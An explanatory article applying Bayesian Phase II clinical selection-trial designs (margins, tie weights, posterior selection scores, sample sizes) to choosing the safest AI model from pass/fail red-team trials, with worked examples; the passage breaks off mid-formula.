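# Choosing the safest of several AI models from pass/fail safety tests: Bayesian selection designs, their sample sizes and their limits

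## Why treat the choice of a model as a selection trial?

A selection trial is a study that compares several options on a yes-or-no outcome in order to choose one. Cancer researchers developed the design for Phase II, the middle stage of drug testing, which tries each treatment on a few dozen patients to help decide which one goes on to a large and expensive Phase III comparison. Developers and buyers of AI models face a similar choice. They may have several versions of a model, or several vendors' models, and money for a limited number of red-team trials, in which someone tries to get an unsafe output from a model and then scores the attempt as a pass or a failure.

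Suppose a developer has three candidate models, A, B and C, and will release one of them. The developer can run 300 trials, where a trial is one scored test, such as one response to one harmful prompt. In 100 trials each, A produces 4 unsafe outputs, B produces 7 and C produces 15. These numbers are made up, but developers do make such comparisons. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) describes how Microsoft used safety benchmarks to compare release candidates of its Phi-3 language models throughout safety training.

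The developer wants to know each candidate's failure rate, p, which is the probability that a trial of that candidate ends in an unsafe output. The counts only estimate these rates (at 4%, 7% and 15%), and a second run of 300 trials would give different counts.

### Choosing is easier than proving a difference

The textbook way to compare A with B is to test the hypothesis that their failure rates are equal. If they were equal, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 4 against 7 about 54% of the time, by Fisher's exact test, so the developer has no good grounds for calling A safer than B. For A against C, the same calculation gives 1.4%, which most people would accept as evidence of a real difference. If the true rates of A and B are 4% and 7%, the developer would need roughly 900 trials of each model, by the standard formula, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference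 at the usual 5% significance level.

But the developer doesn't need to show it. The developer will release one model either way, and if A and B are equally safe, it doesn't matter which. The harmful mistake is picking a clearly worse candidate, which is much less likely than picking a slightly worse one. Suppose the developer tests two candidates in 100 trials each, picks the one with fewer failures, and tosses a coin if they tie. If the true failure rates are 5% and 6%, the normal approximation to the binomial gives about a 62% chance of picking the safer model, not much better than a coin toss. If the rates are 5% and 15%, the chance is about 99%.

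In medicine, this tolerance greatly reduces the number of patients a trial needs. Yap, Pettitt and Billingham (2013), in *Screened selection design for randomised phase II oncology trials*, planned a leukaemia study around response rates of 20% and 35%. With 29 patients per arm (an arm is the group on one treatment), picking the higher observed rate finds the better treatment 90% of the time, while a two-sided hypothesis test with both error rates relaxed to 20% needs 91 per arm. Unlike the test, which can end without showing a difference, the selection rule always picks a winner, so when the treatments are equal its false positive rate, in hypothesis-testing terms, is 100%. Yap and colleagues think the rule is appropriate only where it is not crucial which of two similar treatments goes forward. The rule also picks a winner when every option is bad, which matters more for a safety test than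 for a drug that will face another study.

### From ranking to a margin

The idea is older than its use in cancer research. In 1954 the statistician Robert Bechhofer proposed ranking several means in a problem where his colleagues usually used analysis of variance, which tests whether the means are equal. The experimenter specifies a difference between the means and a desired probability of ranking them correctly, and these determine the number of observations.

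Simon, Wittes and Ellenberg introduced ranking and selection to oncology with *Randomized phase II clinical trials* (1985). They saw more value in randomising patients among new agents than in comparing those agents with a standard-therapy control group, a design they did not find broadly useful in Phase II. They choose the treatment with the highest observed response rate and break ties at random.

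For a safety test the rule turns over: take the candidate with the fewest failures. The probability of correct selection, meaning how often the rule would pick the truly best candidate over many repeated studies, then follows from the binomial formula. That formula gives the chance of exactly i failures in n independent trials as b(i; n, p) = C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, where C(n, i) counts the ways to place i failures among n trials. Let the best of K candidates have failure rate p and every rival p + D. Then

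P(correct) = Σᵢ b(i; n, p) × Σⱼ R(i, j) / (j + 1),

where R(i, j) is the probability that exactly j of the K − 1 rivals also have i failures and all the others have more. The terms with j = 0 cover outright wins, and the division by j + 1 is the random tie-break. Planners put all the rivals at the same distance D because, as CUHK's *Simon’s Randomized Phase II Design*, an online calculator from the Chinese University of Hong Kong, explains, that arrangement makes a correct selection least likely. Any rival further behind would only make the choice easier.

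A physician might well prefer a treatment with a slightly lower response rate if it is less toxic, cheaper or easier to give, but a rule that compares only response rates can't take this into account. *A flexible design for multiple armed screening trials* (Sargent and Goldberg, 2001) therefore adds a margin, d, which is the smallest difference in response rates that should settle the choice alone. If the observed rates differ by more than d, investigators choose the treatment with the higher rate regardless of other factors. Otherwise, they choose on other grounds. *Sample size calculation in randomised phase II selection trials* (Dehbi and Hackshaw, 2020) illustrates the rule with a margin of 2.5 percentage points. If the response rates are 22% and 15%, investigators choose the first drug regardless of toxicity. If the rates are 15% and 16%, they treat the drugs as practically equivalent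 in response and choose based on toxicity or other factors.

With d set at 5 points, C drops out because it trails A by 11. B trails A by only 3, so the developer may choose between A and B on price, speed or helpfulness.

To plan the size of such a study, Sargent and Goldberg had to decide how much weight to give a tie. Dehbi and Hackshaw write the chance of choosing the truly better treatment as P(correct) + ρ × P(equivalent), where P(correct) is now the probability that the better treatment leads by more than d. The tie weight ρ is the share of ties in which the better treatment is chosen. For two arms ρ is usually ½, which amounts to a coin toss and assumes that the other considerations are unrelated to the response rate. In a three-arm study ρ is ½ when one other treatment is within the margin and ⅓ when both are.

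The coin-toss assumption looks doubtful for language models. A candidate that refuses more requests will tend to produce fewer unsafe outputs but also be less helpful, so a developer who breaks ties on helpfulness will tend to choose the less safe candidate. A weight below ½ would therefore be more realistic, though nobody seems to have measured how far below ½ it should be.

Another flaw in the rule is that the chance of a correct selection can fall as the study grows, as Zhang and Hu (2013) showed in *Revisit Sample Size Estimation in Phase II Selection Designs*. This happens because the margin is a percentage, while failures are counted in whole numbers. With a margin of 5 points and 99 trials per candidate, a candidate with five fewer failures than the runner-up leads by 5.05 points and is selected. With 100 trials, the same lead is exactly 5 points, which does not exceed the margin,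 so the candidate needs six fewer failures. Zhang and Hu propose stating the required lead as a count instead.

Komaki, Shinoda and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Treatment Selection Design for Phase II Randomised Cancer Clinical Trials*, name three oncology studies that used the design, but Dehbi and Hackshaw consider it rarely used, which they attribute to a technical paper and a lack of software. Some studies apply a margin informally. In COSMIC, a leukaemia study, the investigators agreed to treat a difference of fewer than three responses as ambiguous and to decide by "alternative selection criteria", which the protocol doesn't specify. Investigators could then choose the criteria after seeing which treatment each one would favour. A developer can avoid this problem by writing down the tie-breakers, in order, before the first trial.

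Komaki and colleagues keep the margin and the tie weight but replace the observed difference with a selection score, λ*. This score is calculated from the probability, given the data, that one treatment beats the other by more than d.

### Counts, priors and labels

That probability needs a distribution for each failure rate, and the usual choice is the Beta distribution. It is a curve over the values from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β, and a height proportional to p^(α−1) (1 − p)^(β−1). The prior is the curve that the tester starts with. After x failures in n trials, the likelihood of the data is proportional to p^x (1 − p)^(n−x). Multiplying the two adds the exponents, and the result is another Beta curve, the posterior:

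Beta(α, β) becomes Beta(α + x, β + n − x).

The tester adds the number of failures to the first parameter, α, and the number of passes to the second, β. Komaki and colleagues read α + β as a number of imaginary earlier observations, so the flat prior Beta(1, 1) counts as two such observations, one failure and one pass.

If a candidate passes all of its first 20 trials, a flat prior gives a Beta(1, 21) posterior for its failure rate. The mean is 1/22, or 4.5%, and 95% of the probability lies below 13.3%, so the failure rate could still be above 10%. If the next 20 trials bring one failure, the posterior becomes Beta(2, 40), with a mean of 4.8%, the same as if the tester had entered all 40 results at once. For the three candidates with 100 trials each, the posteriors are Beta(5, 97), Beta(8, 94) and Beta(16, 86).

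Longjohn, Wu and colleagues have already applied the same update to refusals of harmful prompts in *Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025), and they mention choosing between several available models as one reason for doing so. They sample each prompt repeatedly, keep a separate Beta posterior for every prompt, and then combine the posteriors into one figure for the whole benchmark. A medical-style selection trial has only one posterior per candidate, so it doesn't account for differences between prompts.

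A safety test also needs a judge to decide which outputs are unsafe. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines the judge as a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it did not. The judge may be a person, a rule that searches for certain phrases, or another language model, and any mistakes it makes are included in the counts.

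Red-teamers usually report an attack success rate (ASR). Chouldechova and colleagues point out that this is the share of harmful goals that attackers achieve, not the share of attacks that succeed, and that studies differ in how many attempts they allow per goal. In one comparison they discuss, one method had a single scored attempt per goal and the other had 392. If a prompt succeeds 1% of the time on a single attempt, the chance of at least one success in 392 attempts is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%. An ASR can therefore be used as the failure rate in the binomial formula only if what counts as one trial is known and is the same for every candidate.

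### How far the clinical analogy carries

Chouldechova and colleagues compare red-teaming with medical research. In their hypothetical medical study, 65% of patients survive three years on a new treatment and 40% on the standard one. In their red-teaming example, two attack methods have success rates of 0.65 and 0.40. In both examples, the higher rate describes only the cases studied. Calling the treatment or the attack method superior also requires judging that the result generalises beyond those cases and that the rate measures the right thing. They argue that no competent medical researcher would compare two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on another, but that red-teamers often do something equivalent. They use the analogy as a warning and do not propose a selection rule.

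*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), from a security company's research lab, draws a second parallel with medicine, the surrogate endpoint. This is a measurement used in place of the outcome people care about, and it is useful only if it predicts that outcome in the patients concerned. An unsafe output in a test is likewise a surrogate for harm in use.

The table sets out the correspondence for a selection trial. The medical column follows the clinical papers; the other two are inference.

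| Clinical trial | Model test | Quality of the match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Treatment arm | Candidate | Close, if the developer freezes the model, its system prompt and its sampling settings |
| Patient | One prompt, sent once to one candidate | Loose: a patient gives one outcome on one treatment, while a tester can send the same prompt to every candidate many times |
| Response to treatment | Unsafe output | Close, with the direction reversed: the lowest rate wins |
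| Clinical assessment of response | Judge's label | Loose: the judge may misread one candidate's style more often than another's |
| Randomisation | The same prompts for every candidate, or a random split | Loose: see below |
| Patient population | The prompts that the model will meet in use | Loose: attackers choose their prompts and change them |
| Toxicity, cost, quality of life | Helpfulness, price, speed | Loose: helpfulness may pull against safety |
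| Phase III | A larger evaluation before release | Loose: often there is none |

Clinical trials randomise patients because two groups are never alike, and random assignment balances the differences, including those nobody has thought of. A model tester can do better by giving every candidate the same prompts. The candidates' results are then no longer independent, since a hard prompt is likely to be hard for all of them. The formulas above, however, treat the results as independent.

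The lack of a Phase III trial matters more. Yap and colleagues say that nobody should treat the result of a selection design as definitive, because its purpose is to choose which treatment goes into a formal comparison with the best standard of care. A one-in-ten chance of picking the worse arm is tolerable when a larger study will follow, but a developer who releases the selected model straight away accepts the same risk without that study.

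A limited search of preprints and the web found no published study that used a Phase II selection design on AI models, although several papers use similar methods or measures. Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*, treat choosing the best models as a bandit problem. After a short warm-up on all the models, their methods assign more of the human evaluation to the current leaders. They test the approach on machine translation. Tolochinsky, Tenzer and Romano (2026), in *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization*, also use bandit methods, and further reduce the number of evaluations by predicting unobserved scores and correcting for the bias this introduces. *Which LLM to pick?* (2026) measures success by the probability of finding the true best model on a fixed labelling budget, which is the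 probability of correct selection. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) includes rankings with an indifference margin of two percentage points of accuracy, which is similar to d.

The bandit methods waste fewer trials than a fixed design on a candidate as poor as C. The Sargent–Goldberg design fixes the number of trials in advance and gives the developer an agreed procedure for near-ties, but it does not allow for looking at the results midway.

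## How does the posterior rule pick a winner?

Sargent and Goldberg's rule compares observed rates, so it gives a lead of 10 percentage points the same weight after 20 trials as after 2,000. The posterior rule of Komaki and colleagues gives that lead more weight after 2,000 trials.

Komaki and colleagues' formulas are for response rates, where higher is better. For failure rates, the order of subtraction has to be reversed. Counting passes as responses gives the same result, because a candidate with failure rate p has pass rate 1 − p, and the gap between two candidates stays the same size. Developers can therefore enter passes as responses in Komaki and colleagues' web application if they swap the two parameters of any informative prior on the failure rate.

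### From two posteriors to one score

Of the two candidates, X is the one that looks safer and Y is the other. Each has a Beta posterior for its failure rate, from the update described earlier. For each candidate, f is the height of the posterior curve at a given failure rate, and F is the probability that the failure rate is at or below that value.

The probability that X is safer by more than the margin d is

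P(better) = Pr(p_Y − p_X > d) = ∫₀^(1−d) f_X(p) × [1 − F_Y(p + d)] dp.

For each failure rate p that X might have, the integral multiplies the weight X's posterior gives to p by the chance that Y's rate is more than d higher, then adds up the products. It stops at 1 − d because Y's rate can't exceed 1. Multiplying is valid only if the two posteriors are independent.

The probability that the two rates lie within the margin of each other is

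P(within) = Pr(|p_X − p_Y| ≤ d) = ∫₀¹ f_X(p) × [F_Y(p + d) − F_Y(p − d)] dp,

where F_Y is 0 below zero and 1 above one. This integral adds up the same slices of X's posterior, but multiplies each by the chance that Y's rate falls in a band of width 2d around it. Whatever probability remains is P(worse), the chance that X is actually the less safe candidate by more than d.

The selection score combines the first two:

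λ* = P(better) + ρ × P(within).

If λ* is greater than the decision threshold θ, the developer selects X. Otherwise, the developer considers other factors and may choose either candidate.

Komaki and colleagues call P(better) the probability of correct selection, which can be confusing because in Sargent and Goldberg's design that term means how often the design would pick the better model over repeated studies. P(better) is calculated from the results of one study and describes what someone who accepts the prior should believe about the two rates. A design that would usually pick the better model can still produce a low P(better) in a particular study.

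### Five failures against fifteen

Suppose X fails 5 of 100 trials, Y fails 15 of 100, and d is 0.05. With flat Beta(1, 1) priors, the posteriors are Beta(6, 96) for X and Beta(16, 86) for Y.

Eight slices, each two percentage points wide, are enough to do the first integral by hand. The share of X's posterior in each slice is roughly 0.02 times the height of the curve at the middle of the slice.

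| X's failure rate (middle of slice) | Share of X's posterior | Chance that Y's rate is more than 5 points higher | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.006 | 1.000 | 0.006 |
| 3% | 0.205 | 0.994 | 0.203 |
| 5% | 0.364 | 0.957 | 0.348 |
| 7% | 0.259 | 0.850 | 0.220 |
| 9% | 0.115 | 0.662 | 0.076 |
| 11% | 0.038 | 0.441 | 0.017 |
| 13% | 0.010 | 0.248 | 0.003 |
| 15% | 0.002 | 0.119 | under 0.001 |

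The products add up to 0.873, and finer slices give 0.874. The same method puts P(within) at 0.126 and P(worse) at about 0.0003.

A normal approximation is quicker than the exact calculation. The posterior means are 5.9% and 15.7%, so the expected gap is 9.8 points. The posterior standard deviations are 2.3 and 3.6 points, which combine to give the gap a standard deviation of 4.3 points. The 5-point margin is (9.8 − 5)/4.3, or about 1.13, standard deviations below the expected gap, and a normal curve has 87.0% of its area above that point. The approximation gives λ* = 0.870 with a tie weight of 0 and 0.935 with a tie weight of ½, compared with exact values of 0.874 and 0.937.

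With θ = 0.90 and the same data, the developer selects X if the tie weight ρ is ½ but not if it is 0. The decision changes at a ρ of about 0.21, where 0.874 + 0.21 × 0.126 reaches 0.90.

If X fails 5 times, Y must fail at least 16 times for the score to pass 0.90 with a tie weight of ρ = 0, but 14 failures are enough with ρ = ½. Sargent and Goldberg's rule would select X once Y reached 11 failures. P(better) is only about 0.59 at that point, so the older rule can select a candidate whose true lead is only slightly more likely than not to exceed the margin. Komaki and colleagues' rule is considerably stricter in this example, although they say it differs "slightly" from the original.

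The margin also has a large effect on the score. With d = 0 there is no band for ties, so the tie weight drops out and the score is the probability that X has the lower failure rate, which is 0.990 here. With ρ = ½, the score is 0.937 at a margin of 5 points and about 0.74 at 10 points, because the observed gap is then no bigger than the margin. Komaki and colleagues use 5 points in their tables and 10 points when they reanalyse a breast cancer trial. The right margin can't be estimated from the data, because it is the extra risk the developer would accept in exchange for a better or cheaper model. The developer therefore needs to set it before seeing any results.

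The version with d = 0 is already familiar in model evaluation. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), a position paper on small benchmarks, recommends using flat priors and a few lines of code to compute the probability that one language model outperforms another. For candidates A and B from the earlier example, with 4 and 7 failures in 100 trials, the probability that A is safer is 0.81. The paper also cites Altham's 1969 result that Fisher's exact test corresponds to a Bayesian analysis with very conservative priors. In this example, those priors credit A with one extra failure and B with one extra pass. Because there are so few failures, this change of priors raises the probability that B is safer from 0.19 to 0.27, half the two-sided Fisher p-value of 0.54.

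### What the tie weight and the threshold mean

With ρ = 0, a tie adds nothing to the score, so X is picked only if the probability that it is safer by more than d exceeds θ. Komaki and colleagues think this is likely to be too conservative for planning a study.

With ρ = ½ the score treats a tie as a coin toss. Since the three probabilities add up to 1, the formula can be rewritten as

λ* = ½ + ½ × [P(better) − P(worse)].

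With a tie weight of ½, a score above 0.90 means that P(better) exceeds P(worse) by more than 0.80. When P(worse) is negligible, as it is for 5 failures against 15, moving the tie weight from 0 to ½ lowers the threshold for P(better) from 0.90 to 0.80. A developer who reports θ = 0.90 without the tie weight has therefore not fully specified the rule.

With ρ = 1 a tie earns full credit, and λ* becomes 1 − P(worse), the probability that X is not worse than Y by more than d. Komaki and colleagues note that this could serve as a Bayesian non-inferiority design. A non-inferiority trial tests whether a treatment is at least nearly as good as its rival. It is usually used to accept a drug that is cheaper or gentler than the standard one, not to choose between two options. If both candidates fail 5 times in 100, each has a 0.94 probability of being no more than 5 points worse than the other, so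 both pass at θ = 0.90. The two candidates' scores add up to 1 + (2ρ − 1) × P(within). When ρ is at most ½, the sum is at most 1, so at most one candidate can exceed a threshold above ½.

The middle value is the hardest to justify. In Sargent and Goldberg's planning formula, ρ describes how investigators choose after an ambiguous study. In the posterior rule, a score above θ is enough to select X, and other factors play no part. Half credit therefore represents an even chance of selecting X in a later choice that never happens. Arguably, a developer who regards any gap below d as unimportant should give full credit, since X is then an acceptable choice, and a developer who wants proof of superiority should give none. Half credit is a compromise between these aims, and its main advantage is continuity with the older design.

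As argued earlier, tie-breaking on helpfulness will tend to favour the less safe model, which is a reason to set the tie weight below ½. But X is still chosen over Y unless the weight falls below 0.21. The argument would matter more if Y had 14 failures, because even a weight of ½ would then only just clear the threshold.

Komaki and colleagues suggest setting θ to "a large fraction like 0.80 or 0.90" but give no formula for choosing it. In *Adaptive treatment allocation and selection in multi-arm clinical trials*, Arjas and Gasbarra (2022) drop a treatment when a posterior probability in its favour falls below a small cut-off. They interpret the cut-off as an upper bound on the risk, given the data, that dropping the treatment was a mistake. θ can be interpreted the same way when ρ is 0. At θ = 0.90, the developer then accepts at most a 10% posterior chance that X's advantage is smaller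 than d or doesn't exist. This interpretation doesn't hold when ρ is ½, because the score is then not the probability of any fact about the two models.

Wathen and Thall (2017), in *A simulation study of outcome adaptive randomization in multi-arm clinical trials*, instead use simulation to find the cut-off at which a study of equally good treatments would wrongly select one of them 5% of the time. A developer could set θ the same way in an afternoon on a laptop, and would then know how often the rule declares a winner among equally safe models. Choosing a round number like 0.90 leaves that rate unknown. The planning threshold γ*, which determines the number of trials, is a separate setting from θ, even when they have the same value.

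### When the score falls short

If the score is at or below θ, the developer follows the second branch of the rule and chooses a model based on other factors. A score can fail to exceed θ for two quite different reasons, but the same branch applies in both cases.

Reporting all three probabilities along with the score helps distinguish cases that have similar scores but call for different decisions. For A and B, with 4 and 7 failures in 100, P(better) is 0.26, P(within) is 0.73 and P(worse) is 0.01, which gives a score of 0.63 at ρ = ½. For two candidates with only 10 trials each, one failing once and the other twice, the probabilities are 0.58, 0.22 and 0.19, and the score is about 0.7. In the first case, the developer has fair evidence that the models are practically equal and has little to lose by choosing on price. In the second, the developer knows almost nothing, and there is a 19%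 chance that the apparent leader is the less safe model by more than 5 points, so more trials would help but a price comparison would not.

When the tie weight is low, the branch can also let the developer release a model that is probably less safe. If X has 5 failures and Y has 15, with ρ = 0 and θ = 0.90, the score is the probability that Y's failure rate is more than 5 points above X's, which is 0.874. This is below θ, so the rule allows the developer to release Y because it is cheaper. A simple safeguard, which is not part of the published design, is to require a candidate chosen on other grounds to pass the ρ = 1 test against its rival first. This test uses the probability that the candidate's failure rate is lower than its rival's or within 5 points of it. For Y against X, that probability is only 0.126, so Y would fail at any sensible threshold. For B against A, it is 0.74, which is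 enough if the developer sets the threshold at 0.70 but not at 0.90.

By analogy with the clinical factors listed earlier, a developer could weigh usefulness, cost and over-refusal (turning down harmless requests), in any order.

Komaki and colleagues point out that neither their design nor the original specifies the second factor, and that leaving the decision to clinical judgment "raises concerns about potentially arbitrary outcomes". For cancer drugs, they would like safety to be defined and quantified as the second factor. In a model test, safety is already the first factor, so the one to quantify is probably over-refusal, which is also a yes-or-no outcome and can be scored with the same calculation. If A refuses 15 of 100 harmless requests and B refuses 5, the arithmetic used for X and Y gives B a score of 0.94 on over-refusal at ρ = ½. B would win if the developer had named over-refusal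 as the tie-breaker in advance, with the same margin and threshold.

By releasing B, the developer accepts a 26% chance, from the first calculation, that B's rate of unsafe outputs is more than 5 points higher than A's. Some developers would accept that risk for a model whose refusal rate on legitimate requests is 10 points lower. If a developer would not, that is a sign that it set its margin or its bar for ties too loosely.

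### Three or more candidates

Komaki and colleagues write their formulas for two treatments. With more, comparing each pair separately leaves open how to combine the answers, and the more natural quantity is the probability that a candidate is the best of all of them. Scott (2010), in *A modern Bayesian look at the multi-armed bandit*, gives it for website tests at Google, where the best version is the one with the highest rate of clicks or sales. Reversed for failure rates, the probability that candidate k has the lowest rate is

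P(lowest, k) = ∫₀¹ f_k(p) × ∏ⱼ≠ₖ [1 − Fⱼ(p)] dp.

The symbol ∏ⱼ≠ₖ means multiplying over all the rivals. For each failure rate p that candidate k might have, the product is the chance that every rival's rate is higher. The formula is a single integral over p, however many candidates there are, and a computer can evaluate it almost instantly.

The margin goes in as it does for two candidates. The probability that candidate k beats every rival by more than d is

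P(clear, k) = ∫₀^(1−d) f_k(p) × ∏ⱼ≠ₖ [1 − Fⱼ(p + d)] dp,

and the probability that it is at most d worse than the best of its rivals is

P(near, k) = ∫₀¹ f_k(p) × ∏ⱼ≠ₖ [1 − Fⱼ(p − d)] dp.

With two candidates, P(clear) is P(better), and P(near) is the score at ρ = 1.

To give ties partial credit, the developer needs a rule for ties among several candidates. Sargent and Goldberg's weights for three arms, ½ for a two-way tie and ⅓ for a three-way tie, suggest sharing the credit equally among all candidates within d of the lowest rate. No single integral of this kind covers every pattern of ties, but random sampling does so easily:

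1. Draw one failure rate at random from each candidate's posterior.
2. Find the lowest of the drawn rates, and every candidate within d of it.
3. Divide one point equally among those candidates.
4. Repeat many times, and average each candidate's points.

For two candidates, the average is exactly λ* when ρ = ½. The same samples also give P(lowest) for each candidate, by counting how often its draw is the lowest.

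The number of draws matters when a score is near the threshold. The example code in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* takes 2,000 draws per model. For a probability near 0.90, the standard error is then about 0.007, so a true value of 0.895 could easily be estimated at above 0.90. With 100,000 draws, the standard error is about 0.001, and the calculation still takes well under a second.

For the developer's three candidates, with flat priors and a 5-point margin, the results are as follows.

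| Candidate | Failures in 100 trials | P(lowest) | P(clear) | P(near) | Score with shared ties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 4 | 0.81 | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.61 |
| B | 7 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| C | 15 | 0.001 | under 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

At θ = 0.90 no candidate wins, on any measure that asks for the single best.

### Why near-equal candidates leave no winner

If the developer had never tested B, A's probability of having the lowest rate would be 0.996 instead of 0.81, its score against C would be 0.96 instead of 0.61, and the rule would select A. Including B prevents A from being selected because B is nearly as good, even though nothing about A or C has changed.

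This happens because P(lowest) adds up to 1 across the candidates, as does the score with shared ties. For one candidate to exceed 0.90, the others must total less than 0.10. If all K candidates have identical results, each gets 1/K, so ten candidates would get 0.10 each. Developers who compare several checkpoints of one model (versions saved at different points in training) should expect this outcome, because the checkpoints may differ very little.

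More trials may not help. Scott points out that when several options tie for best, the largest probability need not converge to 1, and probability may keep shifting among the tied options indefinitely. He considers this harmless for a website, since they all earn the same reward. A margin makes the effect stronger. If the true rates of A and B are 4% and 7%, enough trials will show that A's is lower, and P(lowest) for A will approach 1. But the gap is smaller than the 5-point margin, so the score with shared ties will approach ½ for each. No number of trials will then produce a winner, which is what the developer intended when choosing the margin.

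Wathen and Thall simulated five-arm clinical trials without a control group, in which a treatment wins if its posterior probability of being best passes the calibrated cut-off. Each trial had 250 patients, who in the simplest version were assigned to the arms with equal probability. When one treatment had a response rate of 40% and the other four had 20%, the rule selected the best one in 75% of the simulated trials. When the rates rose in steps of 5 points from 20% to 40%, this fell to 19%, because the best treatment now had a close rival at 35%. The rule picked that rival only 3% of the time, so it usually selected no treatment. Even with 500 patients, the best treatment won in at most 39% of trials under any of the assignment methods they used. They also found that if the rule required a lead of 15 or 20 points, the design would be "extremely unlikely" to select correctly in many scenarios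 with real differences.

The percentages don't carry over to a model test, because these response rates are well above the failure rates that most developers hope for and the cut-off is specific to the paper. The pattern should still hold, since it follows from probabilities that add up to 1.

*Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) gives an example of two nearly equal models, though it compares their answer quality, not their safety. In one run on MT-Bench, a benchmark of chat prompts, a judge preferred Model A on 41 of 80 prompts. After repeated sampling, A was the preferred model with probability above 0.75 on only 23 prompts, B on about 20 others, and neither won consistently on the rest. The paper concludes that the two models look interchangeable, which leaves a rule that must name the better one with little evidence for its choice.

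Wathen and Thall's own remedy is to compare each treatment with a common control arm. Several treatments can then succeed, because one treatment's success no longer reduces the probability of another's. In their trials with a control arm, 250 patients and the same stepped rates, the rule selected the best treatment 66% of the time under equal assignment, though it often selected a second one too. For a developer, the natural control is the model already in use. Testing it uses part of the trial budget, and the question changes slightly to which candidates improve on the current model by more than the margin.

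A developer without a control can reverse the rule and eliminate candidates instead of selecting one. Arjas and Gasbarra's method does this during a trial, dropping an experimental treatment when its probability of being best falls below a small cut-off. The control arm gets extra protection because it only has to be within a margin of the best, and P(near) measures the probability of that. Applied once, at the end of the test, a cut-off of 0.05 on P(lowest) removes C (0.001) and keeps A (0.81) and B (0.19). Near-equal candidates don't block each other under this rule, because three equal candidates would each have a probability of a third, far above the cut-off. The rule fails only with more than twenty equal candidates, when each one's probability drops below 0.05. Using P(near) avoids that problem, since any number of candidates can be close to the best at once, but it is more lenient.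 C's P(near) is about 0.055, so a cut-off of 0.05 would narrowly keep it. If the developer eliminates on P(lowest), they then choose between A and B using the tie-breakers they wrote down before the first trial.

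## How many trials does the design ask for, and how often do they settle the choice?

The developer in the running example split 300 trials among three candidates without first checking whether 100 each would be enough. Komaki and colleagues give two algorithms for that check. Both start from guesses at the two true rates and raise the number of trials until the selection score λ* exceeds the planning threshold γ*.

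Their tables list response rates, but with two candidates a developer can read them as failure rates. For example, the row for response rates of 30% and 15% also applies when candidate X fails 15% of its trials and candidate Y fails 30%.

### Two ways to compute a sample size

The first algorithm assumes that the study will turn out exactly as expected:

1. Pick a number of trials, n, for each candidate.
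2. Multiply n by each guessed rate and round the results to whole numbers.
3. Treat these expected counts as if they were data, update the priors and compute λ*.
4. Find the smallest n from which λ* stays above γ*.

The last step says "stays" because rounding makes the score jump about. With rates of 15% and 30%, flat priors, a margin of 5 points and a tie weight of ½, 29 trials each give expected counts of 4.35 and 8.7. These round to 4 and 9, and the score is about 0.92. With 31 trials each, the counts round to 5 and 9, and the score drops to about 0.85. It is above 0.90 for good only from 39 trials onwards. (Komaki and colleagues describe rounding up, but rounding to the nearest whole number is what reproduces their 39.)

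The second algorithm removes most of this jumpiness. Instead of fixing the counts, it draws them at random from binomial distributions with the guessed rates, then averages λ* over the simulated studies. Komaki and colleagues simulate 100,000 studies for each n and choose the n at which the average exceeds γ*.

The table gives some of their results, in trials per candidate, for flat priors and a margin of 5 points. "Expected" refers to the first algorithm and "average" to the second.

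| Failure rates | ρ = 0, γ* = 0.90: expected | average | ρ = ½, γ* = 0.90: expected | average | ρ = ½, γ* = 0.80: expected | average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% and 20% | 53 | 71 | 33 | 40 | 13 | 17 |
| 15% and 30% | 72 | 115 | 39 | 65 | 19 | 25 |
| 25% and 40% | 87 | 145 | 52 | 79 | 17 | 31 |
| 35% and 50% | 94 | 161 | 54 | 90 | 26 | 34 |

The gap is 15 points in every row, but the required number of trials grows as the rates approach 50%, because a yes-or-no outcome varies most from study to study when both answers are equally likely. The one exception, a drop from 19 to 17 in the fifth column of numbers, is due to rounding. A tie weight of ½ lowers the requirement considerably because it adds credit to every score without adding data.

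Komaki and colleagues advise computing both figures and using the one based on the average if the study can run that many trials. This is good advice, but a planner who sees "γ* = 0.90" next to "65 per arm" could still easily make the mistake of thinking that 65 trials per arm give a 90% chance of a decision.

### A typical study and a reliable one

Komaki and colleagues checked their own sample sizes by simulation. They set the true response rates at 30% and 15%, with flat priors, a tie weight of ½ and a decision threshold θ of 0.90. The better treatment's score passed the threshold in 54.6% of the simulated studies with 39 patients per arm, and in 68.4% with 65 per arm. The rest ended without a winner on the main outcome, even though one treatment's true response rate was twice the other's.

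A normal approximation shows why. Suppose X and Y have true failure rates of 15% and 30%. The observed gap between them will average 15 points, and its standard deviation over repeated studies is √(V/n), where

V = p_X(1 − p_X) + p_Y(1 − p_Y) = 0.1275 + 0.21 = 0.3375.

With 39 trials per model, the observed gap has a standard deviation of 9.3 points and must be at least about 13.6 points for the score to exceed 0.90. The expected gap is only slightly larger, so the study has a 56% chance of passing, close to the simulated 54.6%. With 65 trials per model, the standard deviation falls to 7.2 points and the required gap to 11.4, which raises the chance to 69%.

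The first algorithm will always have this weakness, because it finds the n at which a study with exactly the expected result would just pass, and about half of all studies do worse than expected. The figure isn't exactly 50% only because rounding raises n slightly.

With ρ = 0, the approximation implies that when the average score reaches 0.90, a single study has only about a 70% chance of scoring above 0.90, whatever the two failure rates are. Scores can't rise above 1 but can fall far below 0.90, so a minority of very low scores pulls the average down even though most studies score above 0.90.

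Brutti, De Santis and Gubbiotti (2007), in *Robust Bayesian sample size determination in clinical trials*, name the two aims. Under their predictive expectation criterion, n increases until the average posterior probability is large enough, as in Komaki and colleagues' second algorithm. They point out that this guarantees "only an average control". Under their predictive probability criterion, n increases until the posterior probability is likely enough to pass its threshold. A developer who has written the simulation can switch from the first criterion to the second by changing one line to record the share of simulated scores above θ instead of their mean.

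For two candidates, a formula gives a good first estimate:

n ≈ V × [(z_θ + z_c) / (D − d)]²,

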